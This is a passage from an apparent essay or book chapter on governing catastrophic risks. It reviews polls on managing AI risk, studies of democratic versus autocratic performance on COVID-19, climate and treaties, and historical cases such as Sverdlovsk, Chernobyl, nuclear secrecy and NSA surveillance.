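*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered voters in the United States and 120 experts who had published papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Asked "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?", more than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose technology companies. Voters were less inclined than experts to trust national governments with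 the task.

The popular answer combines treaties, which can bind states and authorise inspections, with non-governmental organisations, which usually have no power to stop anyone. The result is therefore clearer evidence of distrust of companies and governments than of support for a strong global authority.

The researchers also asked whether "we" should respond to the risks by pausing AI progress, slowing it, maintaining its pace or accelerating it. Voters were much more likely than experts to want a pause or a slowdown. They also rated the risks, including civilisational collapse, as more likely and more harmful, although both groups thought such extreme outcomes less likely than economic or ethical harms. The researchers could not tell whether voters were too worried or experts too relaxed. The experts may not represent their field, because only 120 of the 8,000 people emailed agreed to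 take part, a response rate of 1.5 per cent.

More recently, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and so has a stake in the answer, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. This majority combines two groups that disagree on an important point. People who want proof of safety would allow development to resume once they had it, while the others want a permanent ban, which would require enforcement for as long as anyone could build the technology.

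Respondents in these polls could also support a pause without giving up anything themselves. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would still want a pause if it meant, for example, slower medical research, government inspection of private computers or a risk that China would go ahead alone.

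## How democracies and autocracies compare on pandemics, climate and treaties

COVID-19 hit nearly every country at about the same time, so governments can be compared on actual deaths and restrictions rather than on results from games and surveys. On the official figures, autocracies did far better. Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, tracked reported deaths in 137 countries. A year into the pandemic, democracies averaged about 58 deaths per 100,000 people, 3.7 times the average of about 16 in other countries.

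Cassan and Van Steenvoort consider three explanations, which could all be partly true. Autocracies may have controlled the virus better, because they could impose lockdowns without much debate. They may have hidden deaths. Or they may differ in other ways, such as having younger populations, who were much less likely to die of the disease. Once the researchers allowed for age, wealth, hospital beds and the strictness of controls, the gap almost vanished for the first months but remained large later in the year. They attribute the remaining gap to false reporting, which they think may have hidden about 400,000 deaths worldwide. They reached that figure by counting everything their model could not explain as concealment, so it is probably too high if they missed any other difference between the countries.

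Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, looked for signs of concealment in governments' behaviour before the pandemic, using an existing index that scores countries by how many economic and social statistics are missing from the World Bank's records. Among 108 countries, those with a better record of disclosure reported more COVID-19 deaths up to December 2020. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for disclosure was associated with about 36 per cent more reported deaths. With disclosure and other factors held constant, regime type made no significant difference to reported deaths. However, Annaka also held the number of confirmed cases constant, so the result provides little evidence about which governments were better at preventing infections.

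### Counting the missing deaths

Excess mortality is a way to estimate a pandemic's death toll without relying on official counts of deaths from the virus. Researchers take all the deaths in a country, whatever the recorded cause, and subtract the number expected from earlier years. If a government leaves the virus off a death certificate, the death normally still appears in the total. The measure is imperfect because it includes people who died of other illnesses when hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent deaths from flu or traffic accidents.

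Comparisons of countries' COVID-19 death rates depend heavily on whether they use official or excess deaths. In *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures*, Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues divided countries into four equal groups by death rate and found that three-fifths of the countries changed group when excess deaths replaced official ones.

Knutsen and Kolvani made the comparison by regime type in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (2022). They used *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021 and democracy ratings from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. The last column below is the sum of the first two.

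| Average deaths per 100,000 people | Officially reported | Unreported | Total excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 more democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| 81 more autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

The autocracies' apparent three-to-one advantage becomes a slight disadvantage. Tanzania is a more extreme case. Its president declared it free of COVID-19 in May 2020, and the country's estimated excess deaths were more than 1,000 times the official count.

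Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official Covid-19 deaths with World Health Organization (WHO) figures for excess deaths in each month from March 2020 to December 2021. In 93 countries with usable records of total deaths, the gap between the two counts was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic, by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month, after they adjusted for age, income, quality of administration and other factors. In a country of 50 million, that difference amounts to about 6,350 more uncounted deaths a month. It was smaller but still clear when they added 65 countries whose total deaths the WHO had to estimate.

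Neumayer and Plümper also found somewhat lower excess mortality in democracies, but only in the smaller sample and with weak statistical significance. Even this result may overstate democracies' advantage because, like Annaka, they compared countries with the same reported infection rate. Such a comparison leaves out the deaths a government avoided by preventing infections, and it makes a country that hides infections look as if it lost an unusual number of people to a small outbreak.

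A gap between the two counts does not prove that anybody lied, because a country that does little testing will miss deaths unintentionally. Wigley (2022), in *Regime type and Data Manipulation*, therefore added two checks on the daily figures. In many datasets whose values range from very small to very large, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1. Invented figures often break this pattern, known as Benford's law. Invented daily counts also tend to vary less from day to day than real ones. Wigley concludes from these checks, and from the gap in deaths in up to 197 states, that autocracies were more likely to underreport deliberately. Neumayer and Plümper warn that the digit test is unreliable where the numbers vary little, but they see no need for sophisticated tests in the case of Belarus, which never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before mid-August 2021.

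### Which governments kept people alive

Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear average effect of democracy on excess deaths after adjusting for wealth, age and population density. State capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions, mattered much more. They measured it by how impartially officials follow the rules, and moving from the least impartial administration to the most impartial was associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people.

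More democratic countries had fewer deaths if they also had a capable state, with administration at least about as good as in Mexico or Poland. They may have had more deaths where administration was worse than in Egypt or Bosnia. These results are weakest for the poorest countries, because many of them keep incomplete death records. *The Economist* filled the gaps with a model that uses 121 indicators, a few of which are themselves measures of democracy.

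*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger result for 2020, before most people could get a vaccine. Across 80 countries, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, against an average of 923. Only ten of the countries were authoritarian, so the estimate mostly compares better democracies with worse ones. The index also covers more than elections and rights. Each point on the score for elections alone was associated with 76 fewer excess deaths per million, compared with 203 for how well the government works and 327 for political culture, which reflects public support for democracy. Governments may find it easier to get people to stay at home when citizens trust public institutions, and elections alone do not create that trust.

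*Association between democratic governance and excess mortality* also found lower excess mortality in stronger liberal democracies, in a sample of 78 countries. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025) found the same with a method that accounts for how a bad outbreak in one country raises deaths in neighbouring countries and in those countries' neighbours. It also found lower death rates under "centripetal" institutions, which bring many groups into one centre of decision-making. A parliamentary government in a unitary state does this, while a federal system with separate branches divides authority. On this evidence, a democracy may benefit from concentrating the power to act, provided that voters and parliament still control whoever holds it.

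In *The politics of COVID-19*, Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023) found no democratic advantage across 155 countries in 2020 and 2021. Democracies did far worse on reported deaths, but there was no discernible difference between regime types on excess deaths. Region, age and wealth explained more of the variation than regime type did, and a cluster of poor autocracies that gave their citizens little economic support did badly. Their best model accounted for only a third of the variation between countries. The lowest and highest excess death rates were both in democracies. Iceland had 47 fewer deaths than expected per 100,000 people, and Bolivia had 735 more.

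Some findings favour autocracies. Karabulut, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Democracy and COVID-19 Outcomes*, found that more democratic countries had higher infection rates, but that a smaller share of people with confirmed infections died. More testing in democracies could explain both results, because it would find more mild cases. Knutsen and Kolvani cite other researchers' finding that democracies waited until more people had died before imposing lockdowns. This is harder to explain away, because lockdown dates are public and governments can't easily falsify them.

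Geography may have mattered more than any of this. *The great divide*, a 2025 briefing by Boyd, Baker and colleagues for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, compared places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it with places that tried only to slow it down. In 2020 and 2021, the first group had 2.1 fewer deaths than expected per 100,000 people, while the second group had 166.5 more. Democratic New Zealand and authoritarian China both aimed for elimination, which is much easier on an island. Boyd and colleagues caution that part of the apparent benefit of closed borders may come from good government.

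Early action can also spare people restrictions later. *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) compared rich island countries and found that New Zealand was the most proactive with its main controls and had the lowest median level of restrictions. New Zealanders gave up a lot of freedom for a few weeks and easy travel abroad for much longer, but for most of the period they lived more freely at home than people in countries that acted later.

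### China

After the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, China built a network for doctors to report new infections to the central government. But when COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, officials silenced doctors who tried to raise the alarm. Li Wenliang, an eye specialist, warned colleagues in a private chat group on 30 December 2019, and the police made him sign a statement that he had spread rumours. The government first publicly confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people. Using a computer model, Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated that starting China's control measures one week earlier would have prevented 66 per cent of its early cases, and starting them three weeks earlier would have prevented 95 per cent.

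The government then acted quickly, locking down tens of millions of people with almost no notice and building a hospital in about ten days. By June 2022 China had reported roughly one death per 100,000 people, compared with 305 in the United States. Estimates based on excess deaths suggest that the early toll in Wuhan was up to three times the official one. But even if the national figure were ten times too low, China's death rate would have been about a thirtieth of America's. For more than two years, then, an authoritarian government with a capable state protected its people from the virus, but it severely restricted their liberty to do so.

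China's government prepared badly for the end of its Covid controls. In late 2022, after the virus had become more contagious and rare public protests had broken out, it dropped most restrictions within weeks, when only about two in five people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues used obituaries from Chinese universities and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the following two months, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government reported fewer than 90,000 deaths in hospital. The central estimate is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, still less than half the American rate up to June 2022.

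China's record therefore partly supports both sides. Secrecy helped the epidemic start and central control then held it back, but the lack of open criticism probably let the government keep one policy too long and abandon it without a plan. New Zealand, by contrast, vaccinated the great majority of its adults before it let the virus in, and its excess mortality stayed low without the government silencing doctors.

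### Emergency measures

Governments everywhere restricted rights during the pandemic, but some went well beyond what disease control required. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, recorded seven kinds of violation in 144 countries between March and December 2020: discrimination, breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend, police abuse, emergency measures with no time limit, sidelining the legislature, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. They did not count ordinary lockdowns or postponed elections as violations.

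During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials in the Philippines confined people in dog cages. In Kenya, police killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews, according to Amnesty International. By December 2020, 43 countries had emergency measures with no end date. A policy brief by the V-Dem Institute reports that restrictions on the media were by far the most common violation. Autocracies committed the most violations, but democracies also committed some.

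The violations were not associated with fewer reported deaths. Excess-mortality studies show that reported deaths are a poor measure, but here the error probably strengthens the conclusion. Governments that censor the press can hide deaths more easily, which should have made the violations look more effective than they were. The researchers left out lockdowns, so the finding is not evidence against them. It suggests that the additional abuses gave no protection against the virus.

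*Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, but held about twice as many on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

### Climate policy

Climate change is a slower test, and a collective action problem between countries. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) studied 185 countries between 1990 and 2004, measuring governments' commitments, such as ratifying climate treaties, separately from changes in emissions. More democratic countries made stronger commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. This gap between commitments and results is somewhat like the one among Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who pledged twice as much as they paid.

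The emission figures are hard to interpret because they cover the 1990s, when factories across eastern Europe closed just as many countries there were becoming democracies. Emissions fell for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. Wealth skews the comparison the other way, because democracies are richer on average and rich countries burn more fuel.

Marina Povitkina (2018) examined 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found lower carbon dioxide emissions in more democratic countries only where corruption was low. This resembles Knutsen and Kolvani's result for COVID-19. In both cases, elections seem to help when officials carry out the elected government's decisions, but achieve little when companies can bribe their way out of the rules. Per Fredriksson and Eric Neumayer (2013) found that a country's accumulated experience of democracy predicted its climate policies better than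 its current level of democracy did, so the benefit may take a long time to appear in a new democracy.

Daniel Lindvall and Mikael Karlsson's 2023 review of this research found that democracies tend to adopt more ambitious climate policies than autocracies, but the evidence that they cut emissions more is mixed. Heilbroner and Jonas thought in the 1970s that authoritarian governments might manage an ecological crisis better, but the statistics offer little support for this view. China now installs more than half of the world's new solar panels and burns more than half of the world's coal. Mittiga would allow authoritarian measures only if they were likely to work, and nobody has shown that they would be likely to work on climate.

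None of this shows that democracies are doing enough. They can outperform autocracies and still fail to prevent dangerous warming.

### Signing and keeping agreements

Neumayer (2002) also found that democracies sign and ratify more environmental agreements than autocracies do. But signing a treaty may mean little. Vreeland (2008) showed that dictatorships that allowed several political parties practised more torture than other dictatorships, and were also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture.

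Compliance can be misleading too, since a state may meet a target without having to change anything. Russia easily met its target under the Kyoto Protocol because its industry had already collapsed. Canada, a democracy with growing emissions, was on course to miss its target and withdrew. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it has since left the Paris Agreement twice, both times after Donald Trump was elected president.

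Military alliances are a harder test, because keeping the promise may mean going to war. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied wars between 1816 and 1944, checking what each treaty required, and found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their commitments. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004), by contrast, found democracies less reliable in coming to an ally's aid, and argued that changing majorities make their policies unstable. The results differ partly because of what counts as keeping a promise, since many alliances do not oblige a state to join every war its ally fights.

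Courts may matter more than elections in whether states keep their treaty commitments. Beth Simmons (2000) studied states that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad, and found that those with a strong rule of law were more likely to comply. After she accounted for the rule of law, democracies were no more likely to comply than other states.

The pandemic similarly tested the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that 173 states have ratified. It allows a government to suspend some rights in an emergency if the government declares the emergency and notifies the United Nations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that, among countries where democracy was already in decline, those that ignored this procedure were more likely to discriminate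 and to violate rights that the treaty never allows governments to suspend. The procedure may have restrained some governments, but those that notified the UN may also have been the ones that already intended to behave better.

Even if democracies are more reliable than autocracies, the difference might not be large enough to solve a weakest-link problem, such as enforcing a ban on making a deadly virus. If ten states join the ban, and each democracy has a 90 per cent chance of complying and each autocracy an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten comply is 35 per cent for ten democracies and 11 per cent for ten autocracies. Inspections that caught most violations early would help either group more than a change of regime would.

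### From COVID-19 to a worse disaster

The WHO estimates that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is roughly eighty times higher. Governments might behave differently in a disaster that large. If a virus killed half the people it infected, voters who resisted masks would probably stay indoors without being told to, which would reduce the need for coercion. A dictator whose own life was at risk would also have more reason to want the truth.

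Speed would also matter more. If infections double every three days, cases grow about tenfold in a democracy that learns of an outbreak at once and debates for ten days before acting. They grow about 160-fold in an autocracy whose officials hide the outbreak for three weeks and which then acts within a day. The comparison favours openness only if the democracy does act after ten days. Britain, despite plenty of public warning, ordered its first lockdown two months after Wuhan's.

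Nearly all these studies also compare averages, but a catastrophe could begin in the single worst-governed country. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) estimates that democracy lowers deaths from epidemics in general by about 70 per cent, other things being equal. That average cannot show how the worst government would handle the most dangerous virus.

The data contain almost nothing about totalitarian rule. North Korea, the clearest present-day example, announced its first outbreak in May 2022. It then reported about 4.8 million cases of fever and 74 deaths, although it was poor and had vaccinated almost nobody. That would be fewer than two deaths per 100,000 cases, far lower than the rate in any country with credible records.

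## Historical cases of dangerous technology under open and closed governments

Nobody can check North Korea's fever figures while its government controls the records. The Soviet Union guarded its records just as closely, but after it collapsed in 1991, researchers read some of its files and interviewed people who had been afraid to talk. Two Soviet accidents therefore provide unusually good evidence of what officials in a closed state knew, what they hid and who was harmed by the secrecy.

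### Secret weapons after the 1972 ban

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons and ordered the destruction of existing stocks. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes that he was under growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. A 1972 convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, but the convention did not provide for inspections.

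*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) draws on the papers of a Communist Party official to describe what followed. From the mid-1970s the Soviet leadership built Biopreparat, a huge, ostensibly civilian research organisation that worked on genetically engineered germs. A plant in Kazakhstan was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Neither side could check the other's claims. A secret American programme would at least have had to survive reporters, congressional committees and changes of president, but those checks could be slow. The US Army sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, and the public did not find out until the 1970s.

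Defectors were the main threat to the secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, fled to Britain and described the programme. The following January the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West slightly more, but backed down a day after the defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials. When the British and American ambassadors protested in May, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter giving a misleadingly selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to the world. Gorbachev's earlier role is unclear, so he may have known more than the letter told him, but if he depended on such letters he could hardly have controlled the programme. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end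 to it in 1992. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the news agency Tass replied with an article titled "A Germ of Lying". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the article as typical of the Soviet response.

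Soviet doctors visited the United States in 1988 and blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Several American specialists thought this plausible but wanted more evidence, which they could not collect until after the Soviet Union had ended. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to work without the hospital records, which the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated. They used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn on to compensate families, along with interviews, gravestones and pathologists' notes. Of the 66 patients they could place on a map, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely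 did again that month. The laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

The state could mobilise people. A commission that included a deputy health minister took charge, medical teams visited the homes of suspected cases throughout the city, and clinics vaccinated about 47,000 people. The vaccine was a Soviet achievement, which *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* credits with a tenfold fall in anthrax among cattle and people by 1960. But much of the effort in Sverdlovsk was misdirected. The teams disinfected kitchens, tested meat and gave antibiotics to patients' families, although anthrax does not spread from person to person. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the army told nobody what had happened, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known.

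Case records collected by Meselson and colleagues suggest roughly how many people an earlier warning might have saved after the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the leak, and by the end of that day at least 21 of the 66 recorded victims had died. At least 27 others did not fall ill until 12 April or later, so they could have been given antibiotics during the ten or more days before their symptoms began. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed neighbourhood, far fewer than the clinics later vaccinated. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, health officials offered long courses of antibiotics to about 10,000 people, none of whom developed the disease. American officials also made a serious mistake by keeping a contaminated sorting office in Washington open for days, and two postal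 workers there died. They did so out of ignorance, whereas the Soviet army knew what its laboratory had been making.

The death toll remains uncertain. Some witnesses put it at about 105, and one article gave a figure as high as a thousand. Meselson and colleagues think their list includes most or all of the dead.

### The first days of Chernobyl

At about 1:25 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. That morning the plant's director signed a report that greatly understated the radiation, according to Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, which draws on Soviet archives. The first official report to the Politburo, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), relayed the health ministry's opinion that nobody needed to leave Pripyat, the town next to the plant. In a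 secret letter to party leaders, the journalist Vladimir Gubarev later complained that the radiation levels in the town had been clear within an hour, but that the local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

Once Soviet leaders in Moscow understood what had happened, they acted quickly. At eight that evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for an evacuation with 1,125 buses from Kiev and the surrounding area. The buses took people out the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. By 11 June the authorities had evacuated more than 90,000 people and sent 201,000 schoolchildren from Kiev and its region to summer camps. They also dug wells to supply Kiev with clean water and built underwater dams against radioactive sludge. When radiation disabled the remote-controlled machines at the reactor, soldiers took over the work. Few democracies could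 have moved so many people and resources so fast, or would have exposed so many conscripts to radiation.

Communist Poland also shows that an authoritarian state could act quickly once it had the facts. Its own monitoring stations detected the fallout before Moscow told it anything, and within days the government gave iodine to more than 10 million children to protect their thyroid glands. In the worst-hit Soviet areas, many children went on drinking contaminated milk. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later counted more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been under 18 at the time, and attributed a large share to that milk. Very few of these patients had died by 2005.

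Officials then hid the harm. On 21 May the Soviet deputy health minister told Ukrainian doctors to record a nervous complaint, without mentioning radioactivity, for patients who had received radiation but did not have acute radiation sickness. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament who copied the Politburo's secret papers, found that the health ministry had raised the permitted exposure tenfold on 8 May. Higher limits in an emergency can be defensible. Japan raised its limit for schools after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but Japanese parents, unlike Soviet parents, knew the figure. They protested, and the government soon promised to aim for a lower one.

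Secrecy at Chernobyl did its greatest damage before the explosion. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, the control rods briefly raised its power instead of lowering it. Engineers had noticed this effect at another plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and Chernobyl's operators did not know how dangerous it was. Promote Ukraine's *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public* describes a significant radioactive release at the plant in 1982, after which the KGB reported on its measures to prevent panic and rumours. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the head of the official investigation told the Politburo in July 1986 that reactors of this type were potentially dangerous. The KGB nevertheless classified the true causes of the accident as secret, and the government publicly blamed the operators.

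A democracy might have hidden some of this as well. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, British officials stopped the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland within days. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report on the causes because he feared it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear secrets. The public first saw the report in 1988. Macmillan could not have hidden the danger itself, because farmers were bound to notice the milk ban.

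### Information that is secret from birth

American nuclear secrecy rested on a public law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered practically all information about making atomic weapons or the material for them unless the government released it. Because the law applied to knowledge and not just to documents, a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be secret as soon as the physicist thought of it. Lawyers therefore describe such information as "born secret".

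The act ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which Franklin Roosevelt had promised to continue after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the promise, so secrecy between two branches of an elected government unintentionally damaged relations with an ally. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bomb, developed its own by 1952. The secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which had already obtained much of the American design through spies such as Klaus Fuchs and tested a bomb in 1949.

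In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate without protecting them. The government asked a federal court to block the article, and Judge Robert Warren did so in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). As far as he knew, this was the first time an American court had barred a publication in this way.

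Warren did not think that Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate a cherished right, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

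The argument has the same weakness as Huemer's calculation about future people. If a possible nuclear war outweighs any loss of free speech, almost any article that might help a weapons programme could be censored, however slight its effect. Warren limited the argument's reach by relying on a specific statute and barring only the technical passages. He also assumed that people can always overthrow a dictator. Caplan argues against world government because they might not be able to. If they can't, both mistakes could be permanent.

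The injunction lasted about six months. The magazine soon asked Warren to lift it. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records the magazine's argument that the article's three key concepts were already public. A researcher had found weapons reports on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. Other newspapers then printed similar information. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up and the article appeared that November.

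Warren counted five countries with hydrogen bombs in 1979. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and many experts doubt India's claim. Morland's article evidently did not cause a rush of new hydrogen bombs. This does not show that publishing weapon designs is safe in general, because a country that read the article still needed an atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists told the court that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. A recipe for a virus could be much more dangerous than Morland's article if readers could follow it with only ordinary laboratory equipment.

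### Who can order a nuclear strike

Courts and newspapers could argue about what Morland might print, but they had no say over when the United States would use its bombs. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed these decisions to a few leaders and experts. He compared this to Plato's proposal that wise guardians should rule. The experts knew more about missiles than the public did, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better at moral judgements, such as how many foreign civilians to threaten or how great a risk of war to accept. He wanted ordinary citizens to study such questions and advise the government.

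In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, whoever wins the election. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Older wars needed large armies, so leaders depended on many people who could refuse to fight. Scarry thinks nuclear weapons remove this check.

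The usual defence of letting the US president alone order a nuclear strike is that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate. This is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but not to let that person start a nuclear war. Even for retaliation, the argument is weakened by the fact that American missile submarines could survive the attack and fire later. However, an enemy's first strike might kill most of Congress, and an enemy who expected a delayed response might be more tempted to attack. Congress could at least require its own approval for first use. Members have proposed bills to do this since 2016, but none has become law.

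Dahl and Scarry are right about the launch decision, but voters have had more influence over other nuclear policies. In the 1950s and early 1960s, public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests above ground. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to press their government. The United States has also given the president alone the power to destroy much of the world, yet it has continued to hold elections. Extreme concentration of one power therefore does not automatically spread to the rest of government, though presidents have so far had no way to use nuclear weapons against domestic opponents.

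### Telephone records after 2001

Phone surveillance gives a government power over its own citizens. The NSA at first collected Americans' call records in bulk on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 it did so with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. The records included the numbers, dates and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal watchdog with access to classified files, analysts using the records started from a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. They could then look up everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with that second group. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspect's number would lead to just over a million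 people.

The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded that the programme was illegal, because the law allowed the FBI to obtain existing records relevant to a particular investigation, while the NSA was collecting nearly everybody's records every day without connecting them to any investigation. The board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* notes that two of the board's five members disagreed with the conclusions.

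These findings are strong evidence against governments that demand bulk data and ask the public to trust that it works, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's cameras. Tracing contacts helps only if the police already have a suspect and the plotters call one another. Someone growing a virus alone in a kitchen might call nobody relevant, but a camera might record the work. The episode also shows that a democracy can discover that a secret power is nearly useless and give it up, though this took about fourteen years and a leak that the government treated as a crime.

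Another law, Section 702, has since put the safeguards to a harder test. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this law, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). That figure measures how often analysts use the material, not how many attacks it prevents. Congress let the law expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the secret court had authorised another year of it in March. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the same court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. By late October the administration had missed the legal deadline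 for publishing the ruling. Some critics also say the oversight board has lost its independence. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had only one member when its staff praised Section 702 in April.

Writers who would accept temporary surveillance often rely on an expiry date, a court and a watchdog to keep it temporary. In this case, the expiry date did not end the surveillance, the public cannot read what the court found, and the president had pushed to remove most of the watchdog's members.

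### Agreements between rivals

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium and every dangerous atomic plant, and inspect all countries. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before any controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

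Soviet secrecy was one obstacle to a deal, since Stalin would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a country that concealed its factories and labour camps. But a democratic Soviet Union would also have had reason to object. Baruch's timetable let the Americans keep their bombs while the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories. If the deal then collapsed, the United States would still have its weapons and would know which Soviet sites to target. The Americans had reason to object to the Soviet timetable, because they would lose their advantage before anyone could check that others were not building bombs. Stalin was already building a bomb, so he may not have wanted any agreement that would have stopped him.

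The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, began to cooperate against smallpox after Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, the United States gave money and staff, and the American doctor Donald Henderson led the World Health Organization's intensified programme from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

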